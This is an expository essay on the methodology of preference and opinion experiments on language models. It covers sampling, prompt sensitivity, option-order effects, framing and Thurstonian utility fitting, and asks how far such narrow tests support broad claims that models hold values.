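# Whether narrow behavioural experiments can support general claims about AI systems' opinions and preferences

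## What preference experiments on language models measure and claim

In preference experiments on language models, researchers ask an AI system a set of questions and infer from its answers what it believes, values or prefers. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues; developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People ask these models for advice on medicine, money and politics, and increasingly let them act without close supervision, so it matters which views a model favours on questions that have no agreed answer. The methods come mostly from opinion polling and economics. The conclusions tend to be broad, such as that models have opinions or that they value some lives above others, but they are often based on only a few questions, or on questions all of one kind.

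In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it preferred to receive 3,000 dollars or a car. When the money was option A, the model answered "A". When the researchers swapped the options, it answered "A" again, this time choosing the car. With 10,000 dollars on offer, it picked the money in both orders, and with 1,000 dollars it picked the car in both. The full set of answers therefore gives some evidence about how the model compares money and cars, but the first answer alone gives almost none.

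Mazeika and colleagues concluded from many thousands of such answers that "value systems have already emerged in AIs". News coverage can reach this kind of conclusion more quickly. The Decoder's news report *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions* covers a set of multiple-choice questions that the nonprofit CivAI put to 20 models. Moving from a model's answer of "A" to a headline like that requires several separate inferences, and each can fail even if the others hold.

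### How researchers obtain an answer

Given a prompt (the text it receives), a language model computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software turns these scores into probabilities and picks a word or fragment at random according to them, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the highest score. If only "A" and "B" are possible and "A" scores higher by d, the probability of "A" at temperature T is 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)). When d is 1, the model answers "A" about 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. Near temperature 0, it answers "A" almost every time, so its answers no longer show whether the lead is narrow or large.

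This is why researchers repeat the question. Mazeika and colleagues asked most prompts ten times at temperature 1.0 and recorded the share of answers for each option. Ten draws give a rough estimate: if "A" comes up seven times, the standard error on that 70% is about 14 percentage points. (They checked whether the settings mattered. Changing the temperature left the average values they fitted to GPT-4o's choices nearly the same, with correlations above 0.99; changing the number of repetitions moved them more.)

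Their questions were forced choices, in which the model had to name one of the listed options. Each prompt described two outcomes as observations about the state of the world, asked which implied state the model would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". It offered no neutral option, such as "no preference" or "it depends". The researchers tested 23 models, using outcomes from a list of 500 that ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike. They asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. This precaution, called counterbalancing, is meant to cancel order effects, the tendency to pick an option because of its position or label, as GPT-4o did with the car.

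The elicitation protocol consists of these decisions about wording, options, order, room for reasoning, sampling and scoring. Protocols differ even among closely related studies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, a public website by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), ranks people, companies and countries by a method that follows *Utility Engineering*. Its prompts ask for a brief reason before the choice, and it runs each pair once in each order instead of ten times. It also discards refusals, so the ranking uses only the pairs for which the model agreed to pick, and would look complete even if the model had declined half the questions about politicians.

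Economists also distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say when asked, from revealed preferences, which are what their choices in a concrete situation imply. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, imagines a man who insists that he loves classical music but whose Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in a year. By this distinction, a forced choice between two described outcomes yields a stated preference, because neither outcome happens as a result. Mazeika and colleagues also classify their main method as measuring stated preferences, though in their robustness checks they call the same sort of answers "revealed preferences". The slip matters a little because economists trust revealed preferences on the grounds that a wrong choice leaves the chooser worse off, whereas a model loses nothing by answering "A" to a hypothetical question.

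### Six claims that one answer can seem to support

A narrow experiment uses few wordings, formats, issues or settings compared with the range that its conclusion covers. A general claim is a statement about what a model believes or prefers overall. Getting from one to the other takes a chain of claims:

1. The model gives this answer to this prompt at this rate.
2. It gives the same answer to equivalent wordings of the question.
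3. It leans the same way when the choice comes up in other tasks.
4. The pattern extends to issues that nobody tested.
5. The pattern predicts what the model does.
6. The answer expresses the model's own opinion or preference.

One question from the CivAI demo shows the large gap between what preference experiments measure and what people claim from them. The demo asks models "Who is your favorite person?" and offers Mahatma Gandhi and four technology executives as options. In ten test runs by The Decoder's reporter, nearly every model picked Gandhi. Two Grok models always picked Elon Musk, who runs xAI, the company that makes them.

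That result is decent evidence for the first claim, though it is still an estimate. A model that picked Musk 75% of the time would pick him every time in about one of every eighteen runs of ten. The result is no evidence for the second claim, because repeating a prompt doesn't vary its wording or the order of the names. Testing that claim would require shuffling the names or asking whom the model most admires. If the answer then changed, the result would show prompt sensitivity, meaning that the model's answers are affected by changes that should make no difference.

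Even if a model's answer survives every rewording, it is still only an answer to a quiz question. Finding out whether the model also flatters Musk when a user asks it to edit a magazine profile requires an experiment with such tasks, because the deployment context (the larger task in which a choice arises) is different. A stable favourite among five names is also weak evidence about a sixth, and weaker still about the death penalty, which the same demo also covers. Conduct needs its own test as well. To learn whether an agent shopping for internet access would choose Musk's satellite service over a cheaper rival, researchers have to observe what it buys. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) examines this link between preferences and behaviour, and distinguishes itself from earlier studies that inferred preferences from choices in value trade-offs.

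One Grok model explained its choice by noting that xAI built it and that Musk founded and leads xAI. This may be the model's own preference, or it may be the answer a system gives when playing the part of an xAI product. Repeating the same question could not show which explanation is correct.

The claims above do not strictly build on one another. A pattern can predict conduct in one narrow setting without extending to any other issue, and for many practical purposes that is enough. But evidence for one claim does not by itself support another. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes a similar distinction for surveys that compare models with national cultures. It separately tests two assumptions, stability (the result reflects the model rather than the evaluation's design) and extrapolability (agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement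 on others). Stability is close to the second claim above, and extrapolability is the fourth. The paper adds a third assumption, steerability, which is that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a given culture's perspective.

Publications differ widely in how far along this chain their claims go. The Center for AI Safety describes its dashboard as measuring "each model's OWN preferences and values", which is the sixth claim. Its evidence is forced choices under four question wordings for people, three for companies and two for countries. The wordings pose different questions, such as whom the model trusts to do the right thing and whom it cares about more. Agreement among the answers would give the claim some support, but disagreement would not show that the model's preferences are unstable, because a person can sensibly trust one colleague and care more about another.

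*Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, September 2026), written for Penn State University, reports on an experiment about allocating a scarce organ. The rest of its headline is "AI chatbots do not make the same moral choices humans do". One allocation problem is a fair test of how models allocate kidneys, but it provides little evidence about their moral choices in general. *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) has an equally broad title and describes a test that cost under 20 dollars. However, Gundlach calls the test exploratory in the first lines and lists the robustness of the answers among the things still to check.

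Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) is more restrained. The researchers analysed 300,000 real conversations with Claude, the company's model, and described the values that Claude "expresses" in its responses, wording that does not make the sixth claim. Because the data come from tasks that users brought to Claude, the third claim requires much less extrapolation than it does for a quiz.

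### Two meanings of "preference"

Part of the disagreement over the last two claims is about what "preference" means. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces the dispute to 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson set out to rid economics of utilities that nobody could observe. On the behavioural view that grew out of his programme, preferring tea to coffee is nothing more than choosing tea when both are available, or being someone who would. On the mentalist view, a preference is a state of mind that helps to cause this pattern of choices.

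Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends a mentalist account, in which a preference ranks alternatives by everything the agent considers relevant and, together with beliefs and constraints, explains what the agent does. His main objection to the behavioural view is that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows the chooser's beliefs. Beck gives the example of a woman who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers from this that she likes wasabi will mispredict her later choices. Hausman adds that people have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as who wins an election. The behavioural view also has trouble explaining choices, because if preferring the vegetarian dish consists in choosing it, the preference cannot have caused the choice.

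Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, grants part of this. She argues that the theorist must describe the options as the chooser sees them, but can then still treat preference as choice. On that description, the wasabi eater chose what she took to be avocado. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues against treating preferences as mental states. Suppose someone drinks coffee one morning but tea the next, when she has an important meeting and wants steady nerves. To make these choices consistent, decision theory has to give her preferences over very finely described options (coffee on a day without a meeting, tea on a day with one), and it is implausible that she has all these attitudes in her mind. The behavioural view doesn't require an account of the chooser's psychology, so it can be applied to creatures whose psychology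 is unlike ours. Thoma points out that researchers have applied decision theory to rats and pigeons with some success.

Hausman replies that actual choices are no more finely described than mental states, and that a disposition to choose tea if one believed both drinks were on offer is already a mental state. But he follows the philosopher Francesco Guala in accepting that one may attribute preferences, understood as dispositions that depend on beliefs, to committees, animals or robots, and he limits his own mentalist account to human beings. Beck thinks mentalism and behaviourism are less starkly opposed than they look, because a functionalist identifies a mental state by its causal role, whatever mechanism fills it, and so can ignore the inner details as a behaviourist does.

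For language models, the behavioural meaning is the easier one to support, and a researcher who adopts it can set aside most of the puzzle about ownership. But "would choose" covers situations that nobody has observed, so adopting this meaning does not make the claims about wording, tasks and untested issues any easier to support. Hausman's list of five assumptions that economists make about preferences illustrates the problem. Mazeika and colleagues define coherent preferences by two of them, completeness (for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent) and transitivity (whoever prefers x to y and y to z prefers x to z). The other three, which Hausman says economists usually rely on without stating, are that preferences do not shift with context, that they remain stable over the period in question, and that they determine choices. A set of answers could be complete and transitive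 within one protocol and still fail these three.

The model's beliefs also affect its answer. A prompt that asks which *implied* state of the world the model prefers encourages it to infer what else would be true if the stated news were true. Its answer then combines an evaluation with those inferences, and a reader can't separate the two when the answer is only the letter "A".

Mazeika and colleagues claim more than a pattern in a model's choices. They write that the utilities they fitted (numbers that summarise those choices) provide a value system that guides the model's actions. This is a causal claim, so it needs the second meaning. To their credit, they also looked for traces of these numbers in the models' internal activations, a kind of evidence that choices alone cannot provide.

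"Opinion" also has a thin and a fuller sense. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, extend the dispute to beliefs, which behaviourists regard as shorthand for behaviour and mentalists regard as real phenomena, comparable to electrons in physics. In the thin sense, a model has an opinion on the death penalty if its answers consistently lean one way. In the fuller sense, it holds some judgement about the death penalty and answers as it does because of that judgement. Most readers will take a headline that AI models "have opinions" in the fuller sense, but a multiple-choice demo can at best support the thin one.

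### Unstable answers in people

Earlier experiments on people raised the same difficulties. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none; 72% chose the first. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would; only 22% chose the first. This kind of reversal between logically equivalent descriptions is called a framing effect.

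Mazeika and colleagues cite that paper as a reason to record probabilities instead of single answers, and to average over the order of the options. Averaging works well when the variation is noise, but it can mislead in cases like the disease problem. The mean of 72% and 22% is 47%, which suggests near indifference, although neither group of students was close to indifferent.

Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two interviews, compared with the 10 expected by chance. On one question, about the government's role in housing and electric power, the answers fitted a simple model in which a minority held firm views and everyone else responded as if at random. Converse concluded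 that many respondents had no attitude on the matter and answered because an interviewer had asked them to.

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a more charitable explanation of why people's survey answers change. They argued that most people hold considerations that pull in different directions, and that they answer a question by averaging over whichever ones are in mind at the time. Recent events or earlier questions bring different considerations to mind, which changes the answer. On this account, a person can switch sides between interviews and be sincere both times.

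Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) drew on a different kind of reversal. Many people choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, yet put a higher selling price on the second. Setting a price shifts their attention from the odds to the money. Slovic inferred that people often construct a preference while answering, and that the way they are asked partly shapes it.

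These findings did not persuade researchers that people have no preferences. Converse allowed that some respondents held real and lasting views on questions that others answered at random. Hausman regards the standard assumptions as idealisations that people constantly violate, but still holds that incomplete preferences are preferences. The findings did reduce how much a careful researcher would infer from one answer to one question. By the same reasoning, an unstable answer from a language model does not prove that the model lacks preferences. A stable answer under one wording also proves little. An experimenter who had run only the first version of the disease problem would have found a clear majority for certainty, and repeating it with more students would only have made the finding look firmer.

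## How wording, option order and answer format change the answer

Researchers test for prompt sensitivity by asking a model the same question while changing the phrasing, the order of the options or their labels, but not the meaning. GPT-4o's answers about the car and the 3,000 dollars failed such a test.

Researchers commonly measure how much the answers change in two ways. The change rate is the share of questions on which the model picks a different option, and the mean shift is the distance the average answer moves along a scale. If a model switches from yes to no on 20 of 100 questions and from no to yes on another 20, its change rate is 40% but its mean shift is zero. The mean shift matters more to someone who wants to know which way a model leans overall, while the change rate matters more to someone who will ask it one question and act on the reply.

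A change rate also needs a baseline, because sampling alone makes answers vary. A model that picks "A" over "B" with probability p gives different answers to two identical prompts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 32% when p is 0.8. A rewording that changes 35% of such a model's answers may have had almost no effect. Researchers can account for this by setting the temperature to zero, or by repeating each version many times and comparing the proportions.

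### When two prompts ask the same question

It can be hard to tell which changes to a prompt keep its meaning fixed. One useful check is whether a careful person who understood both versions could answer them differently without contradicting herself.

A model might be asked "Should a doctor report a patient who keeps driving despite having seizures?", with the options "A. Yes" and "B. No". Swapping the options to "A. No" and "B. Yes" doesn't change the meaning of the question. If the model answers yes 90 times in 100 before the swap and 50 times in 100 after it, the letters or their positions must have affected its answers.

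The researcher could instead ask, "Is it wrong for a doctor not to report the patient?" This question is about whether the doctor has a duty to report, and a person can think that reporting is better without thinking that a doctor who stays silent does wrong. If the model's yes answers fall from 90 to 50, it may be drawing that distinction, or it may be mishandling the extra "not". A follow-up question about whether a doctor may decline to report would help. It is consistent for the model to answer that reporting is advisable but optional, but answering no to both questions is a contradiction.

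Wording can also hint at something about the person asking. "Wouldn't you agree that the country is more united now?" suggests that the speaker expects a yes. A model that follows the hint may have understood the question, but its answer still depends on who is asking, which is a problem for reporting it as the model's opinion.

### Early questionnaire studies

Much of the early work used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions that places people on a left–right economic scale and a libertarian–authoritarian social scale. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 studies that had given it to language models. Only three had tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompts. Most of the 12 had instructed the models to pick an option. When Röttger and colleagues left that instruction out, even the most compliant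 of ten models gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the propositions.

Researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B a political test of 62 propositions, using ten near-identical openings, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and the same question with "view" in place of "opinion". At temperature zero, GPT-3.5 agreed with a proposition under one opening and disagreed under another in 23 of the 62 cases, and Mistral did so in 14. When the prompt told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the propositions, its position moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020.

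Both models nevertheless stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten openings. The experiment therefore weakens claims about how far left a model is more than it weakens claims about which side it is on. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by David Rozado in which political leanings also kept their direction across several questionnaires.

Changing the answer format had a more lopsided effect. Röttger and colleagues asked the same two models to take a clear stance in free text, for instance in a blog post. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the majority answer went from agreement in the multiple-choice format to disagreement in the free text. It never went the other way. A change of political view would hardly be so one-sided, so part of the effect is probably a habit of agreeing with listed statements, or of disagreeing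 in essays. (A blog post is also a different task, which brings in further influences.)

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether models share people's biases in answering surveys. They built 2,578 pairs of survey questions. Some pairs differed in ways known to sway people, such as reversing the options or inviting agreement. Others differed only by typos or scrambled letters, which people tend to read past. None of the nine models consistently followed the human pattern, and all nine changed their answers significantly in response to misspellings. Models trained on human ratings of their responses reacted less to the changes known to sway people than versions without that training did, but more to the typos. Researchers therefore can't assume that a questionnaire will distort models' answers in the same ways it distorts people's,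 or that the standard corrections will work.

Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner gave dozens of models questions from a United States census survey in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They found that the answers depended largely on the position and label of the options. When they randomised the order to cancel these effects, the answers moved towards an even spread over the options.

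In contrast, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), by Jared Moore, Tanvi Deshpande and Diyi Yang, found that models, including GPT-4o, were relatively consistent across paraphrases, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The study used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. Models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

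Part of this disagreement comes from how the studies measured consistency. Röttger and colleagues counted a proposition as unstable if any of ten versions produced a contradiction, so adding versions can raise that count but not lower it. Moore and colleagues measured how similar the answers were overall, and a few contradictions barely lower that figure. The studies also tested different models, and GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B were weaker than GPT-4o.

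### Option order and labels

Khan and colleagues tested five leading models of late 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They took 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with four answers in order of strength. One question asked how important religion is in the respondent's life. In one version 1 meant "very important" and 4 meant "not at all important", and in another the numbers were reversed. They also varied whether the model had to reply with the number alone or with the full text of the option. They set the temperature to zero and averaged three runs of each prompt.

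All five models changed their answers significantly. Khan and colleagues put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the mean shifts with the variation between 15 countries on the same questions (a standard deviation of 0.114). The shifts were often larger. Neighbouring answers on a four-point scale are a third apart, so a model that moves one step in the same direction on about one question in three has a mean shift of 0.114.

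Changing how the options are numbered could move a model past several countries, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say which country the model resembles. This doesn't show that models are less steady than people, because the benchmark compares a single respondent with national averages, which differ much less than individuals do. A fair comparison would give the same people both versions of the survey.

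A model's habit of choosing answers by their position can look like a political opinion. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on survey questions paired with the typical answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They used eleven mixes, with one group's share of the answers ranging from 0% to 100%. Among the model's answers that matched either group's majority answer, they measured agreement as the share that matched the first group's. Training on more Democratic answers produced higher Democratic agreement.

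They then reversed the options but left the numbers in place. In most cases the effect reversed as well, so that more Democratic training now produced *lower* Democratic agreement. The models seem to have learned to favour certain numbers. That can look like an opinion because the options on such questions often run in order of strength, and one group's usual answer may have the higher number more often. In the religion questions used for training, one group's majority answer had the higher number 67% of the time. A model that had learned only to favour high numbers would tend to choose that group's answers, whatever the questions were about.

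Other changes had less consistent effects. Rewording the instruction, for example to "Which statement is closer to your own view?", changed the range of agreement scores by at most 0.15. Replacing the numbers with letters shrank that range by up to 0.19 in models with one stage of training and by up to 0.60 in models with further stages.

Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness in three ordinary chat models without the opinion training, so training on numbered lists may not be the only cause. They compared the answers given in each format with those given in four others. Answers to the reversed list differed most, on 47% to 51% of questions, compared with 36% to 39% for the standard list. All three models were small, so the percentages may not apply to the systems most people use.

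Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found a similar error in a published result. Kazuhiro Takemoto had asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, labelling the scenarios "Case 1" and "Case 2". For Llama 2 7B, Oh and Demberg reproduced Takemoto's findings almost exactly, including apparent preferences for sparing the elderly and people of high status. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the model chose "(B)" in nearly every valid answer, and most of its apparent preferences reversed.

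A model that always picks "(B)" should show no moral preference, but it appeared to show one because the scenarios were unbalanced. In about three quarters of the comparisons between old and young, for instance, the old people were in the same numbered case, so a preference for a label looked like a preference for the elderly. After Oh and Demberg regenerated the scenarios with an even split, two versions of the OLMo model showed almost no preference on many dimensions, though larger models, including GPT-4, still showed some.

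Oh and Demberg also counted changed answers scenario by scenario. Swapping the contents of the two cases changed 78% of choices for Mistral 7B and 19% for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. They write that a robust model should score 0%, but they ran these tests at temperature 0.6, where even identical prompts produce some disagreement. Sampling noise might account for part of the 19%, though the 78% is far too high for it to explain.

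### Scale length, roles and ways of rating

Khan and colleagues' other stability experiment used choices about job applicants instead of direct questions about values. From a set of 813 cover letters for technology jobs, they had GPT-4o rewrite letters in two opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist. This gave 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions devised by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, or 600 pairs in all. The models then rated the letters under four kinds of change:

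- They compared two letters side by side, or rated each one separately.
- They used a scale of four, five or six points.
- They took the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.
- They gave only a rating, or gave two or three sentences of reasoning as well.

The table shows the effect sizes that Khan and colleagues reported, with those that passed a significance test at the 5% level in bold.

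| Cultural dimension | Side by side or separate | Scale length | Role | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism or collectivism | 0.043 | **0.069** | **0.293** | 0.178 |
| Indulgence or restraint | **0.168** | **0.088** | 0.064 | **0.487** |
| Long-term or short-term orientation | 0.053 | **0.067** | **0.367** | **0.770** |
| Masculinity or femininity | **0.076** | 0.031 | 0.088 | **0.283** |
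| Power distance (acceptance of hierarchy) | 0.025 | **0.046** | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | **0.102** | **0.043** | **0.338** | 0.298 |

Scale length had the smallest effects, and the scoring may have created some of them. "Very likely" was the top of the four-point scale and scored 1.0, but the six-point scale had "extremely likely" above it, so the same words scored 0.8. A model that gave an identical verbal answer on both scales would have appeared to change its mind. (The five-point scale also added a neutral midpoint, which raises a separate question about indifference.)

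The changes of role produced larger effects. Khan and colleagues call these changes trivial because the three roles should not lead to different views of a letter's quality, but this is doubtful. A hiring manager wants an employee, while an applicant wants a letter that will get them hired. The hiring manager's prompt also described an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", which is a reason to favour a letter with a long-term outlook, and the role had its largest effect on long-term orientation. A sensible person could give different ratings after reading these prompts, so the result shows that context affects a model's ratings but is weak evidence of inconsistency.

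Rating letters separately rather than side by side also changes the judgement somewhat, because a weakness may be obvious only next to a better letter. People are known to judge differently in the two settings.

The effect sizes also need to be read with care. For the two-way comparisons, the paper's formula multiplies each condition's average by its share of the ratings before subtracting. Taken literally, this gives a result above zero whenever one condition has more ratings, even if the averages are equal. That may be why an effect of 0.298 failed the significance test, which kept the group sizes fixed, while one of 0.076 passed. The tests are therefore a better guide than the effect sizes. By those tests, 14 of the 24 effects are real changes in the ratings, though a consistent rater could also make some of them.

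### Negation

Moral questions seem to offer a cleaner test, because a researcher can state a proposal and its opposite. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman who cannot afford surgery for his daughter has the chance to rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" in one version and "He should not rob the store" in another, 30 times each. The researchers counted agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the act.

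If disagreeing with "should not" counts as endorsement, four small open models endorsed the acts 24% of the time under "should" and 77% under "should not". The raw answers suggest a simpler description, that the models mostly disagreed with whatever proposal they saw, since they agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" 23% of the time.

Commercial models' answers changed less on average. Endorsement rose from 25% to 34% in the American models and fell from 37% to 21% in the Chinese ones. But some individual cases changed much more. In the robbery case, the American models' endorsement rose from 40% to 98%, meaning they almost always rejected the statement that he should *not* rob the store.

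Someone who thinks an act is permissible but not required can consistently reject both the statement that a person should do it and the statement that the person should not. Elkins and Chun recognised this and had two trained annotators label 198 responses by the stance they expressed. Only one response described the act as permissible but not required, so this view probably doesn't explain much of the instability. This explanation isn't fully ruled out, though, because a model that has to write "agree" or "disagree" first has little room to express the view.

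A bigger problem is that the scoring miscounted endorsements. According to the human labels, 39 of the 102 responses it counted as endorsements did not endorse the act, and 25 of those opposed it. Averaged over all 16 models, the automatic count gives about 28% endorsement under "should" and 42% under "should not", while the estimates based on human labels are 34% and 26%. The label-based estimates are rough because so few responses were labelled, but even the direction of the overall effect depends on whether one counts the one-word verdict or reads the explanation.

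*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a companion audit by the same researchers, reports a larger headline number. Across 23 models and four framings, it found an average gap of 52 percentage points between the framing with the most endorsement and the one with the least. This gap measures more than the effect of the word "not", because two of the four framings also add a goal to the proposal. One says that the parents should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store. A reader could disagree because they think the girl should be saved in some other way, and the scoring would record support for robbery.

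Both audits found wide differences between models. Across the four framings in *Framing Instability*, the gap was 18 points for GPT-5.1, 71 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 86 for Phi-4-mini. Gemini 3 Flash had an 18-point gap there but none in the companion audit, so a model's stability score can depend on how researchers process its answers. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the gaps in either audit, which counts against random sampling as the cause.

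### Gains, losses and a vote

Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem varied only whether outcomes were described as lives saved or lives lost. Wang and Zhang's *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related problem, a vote in which every living person must choose A or B. Everyone who chooses A survives, but those who choose B survive only if enough others choose B too. One prompt framed the choice around the individual, stating that you will survive if you choose A and may die if you choose B. The other framed it around the group and stated that a majority for B would save everyone.

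Nearly all models chose A with the individual wording, but many switched to B with the group wording. Claude models chose B in 3 of 40 answers with the individual wording and in 39 of 40 with the group wording. For GPT models, the figures were 2 of 99 and 67 of 100. Grok models changed least, from 14 of 40 to 21 of 40, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The two prompts lead to the same outcomes, except that the group version leaves an exact tie undecided. But a voter also has to guess what others will do. If others are reading the same text, a prompt that draws attention to a majority for B makes that majority more likely, and B becomes a safer choice. A model could therefore change its answer between wordings without any change in its preferences. Asking it to predict the vote under each wording would help to show whether this happened. This explanation cannot apply to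 the disease problem, because nothing in it depends on other people's choices.

The evidence for such large effects is also limited. Wang and Zhang used one pair of prompts and asked each model five times per wording. They pooled the answers by family, although five answers from one model are not independent observations. The appendix lists six Claude models, which would give 30 answers per wording, but the results show 40. The swings for Claude and GPT are too large to be sampling accidents, but one vote is weak evidence of how much gain-and-loss wording matters elsewhere.

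### Answering with or without reasoning

The largest effect in Khan and colleagues' cover-letter experiment, 0.770, came from asking for reasoning, but the reasoning itself may not have caused it. Although the prompt told the models to reason before rating, the reply template put the rating first. A language model writes its reply in order, so reasoning that comes after the rating cannot have influenced it. If the models followed the template, the experiment measured the effect of being told to justify a rating.

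Elkins and Chun's response form also put the decision before the explanation, and they acknowledge in *Framing Instability* that it captures an immediate stance. To test deliberation better, they compared two versions of Grok 4.1, one of which reasons before it replies. The gap between framings was 47 points without reasoning and 20 with it. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, other model families improved less, and reasoning made the results worse in some scenarios. The two versions of a model may also differ in their training, so reasoning may not explain all of the improvement.

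Reasoning can change a model's answer as well as its stability. Liu and colleagues found that models exaggerated whichever group's opinions were more common in their training data when they answered directly, but stayed close to the actual mix when they reasoned. In Tjuatja and colleagues' older experiments, letting models explain their answers made little difference.

An answer is better evidence about a system when it is produced the way that system normally answers, either directly or after reasoning. Many of the results above come from direct answers by models several generations old, so they are a poor guide to how much option order or negation would affect a current model that reasons before it replies.

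## How many pairwise choices are turned into a scale of values

Wording and option order can change a model's answers, so no single answer is good evidence of what the model values. The best argument for general claims relies instead on the premise that thousands of choices, each unreliable by itself, can be so consistent with one another that one scale of values predicts them all. Mazeika and colleagues built the best-known version of this argument.

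The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs. If a model reacted to each pair separately, knowing some of its answers would hardly help to predict the rest. If it ranked all the outcomes on one scale, researchers could place them on that scale using a fraction of the pairs, then predict the model's choices on the others. Such predictions can easily fail, so their success is some evidence that the model uses a single scale.

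### Fitting numbers to choices

A utility model is a statistical model that gives each outcome a number, its utility, so that differences between the numbers predict choices. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, which takes its name from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In this model the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μx and standard deviation σx. The chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility on that occasion. If the two utilities vary independently, the probability of choosing x over y is:

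P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Suppose that receiving a kayak has a mean utility of 1.0, receiving a horse has a mean of 0.4, and both have a standard deviation of 0.6. The difference between the means is 0.6, and the square root of 0.36 + 0.36 is about 0.85. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, so the model should choose the kayak about 76% of the time. With standard deviations of 0.2, the same means would give 98%.

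To fit the model, a program runs this calculation in reverse, searching for the 500 means and 500 standard deviations that best match the observed choices. The researchers asked about only some of the pairs. They started with a random selection, fitted the model, and then asked about pairs whose fitted means were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. This gave better predictions than asking the same number of questions about random pairs. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which borrows the method, describes fitting 500 items from 12,500 comparisons, about a tenth of the number of possible pairs.

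The zero point and unit of the resulting scale are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every mean, or doubling every mean and standard deviation, changes none of the predictions. A negative utility therefore does not show that a model dislikes an outcome. The predictions depend only on the gap between two means relative to their standard deviations, so two outcomes are far apart when the model almost never reverses its choice between them.

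### Evidence for a single scale

No scale can represent a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples from each model's choices and found that cycles were rarer in more capable models, falling below 1% in the largest. They measured capability by the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. More capable models also chose more decisively.

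That is far better than chance, but the choice of outcomes makes cycles less likely. In a list that includes a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike, most random triples contain outcomes that differ widely in value, and few choosers would rank those in a cycle. People also violate transitivity mostly when options are nearly equal in value. A low rate of cycles is therefore stronger evidence for a broad ranking than for the order of outcomes with similar values.

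The researchers then tested the fitted utilities on pairs they had kept out of the fitting. The share of pairs where the utilities correctly predicted the model's favoured outcome rose steadily with capability. A prediction counts as correct if it identifies the favoured outcome, whether the model chose it 51% or 99% of the time, so this measure too reflects how a model ranks outcomes rather than how much more it values one than another.

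Gambles give some evidence that the sizes of the gaps between utilities are also meaningful. The researchers asked models to compare outcomes with gambles such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. The fitting procedure does not force a gamble's utility to equal the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes, but in more capable models the two were close. The same held when the prompt gave no odds. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election roughly matched the average over individual candidates.

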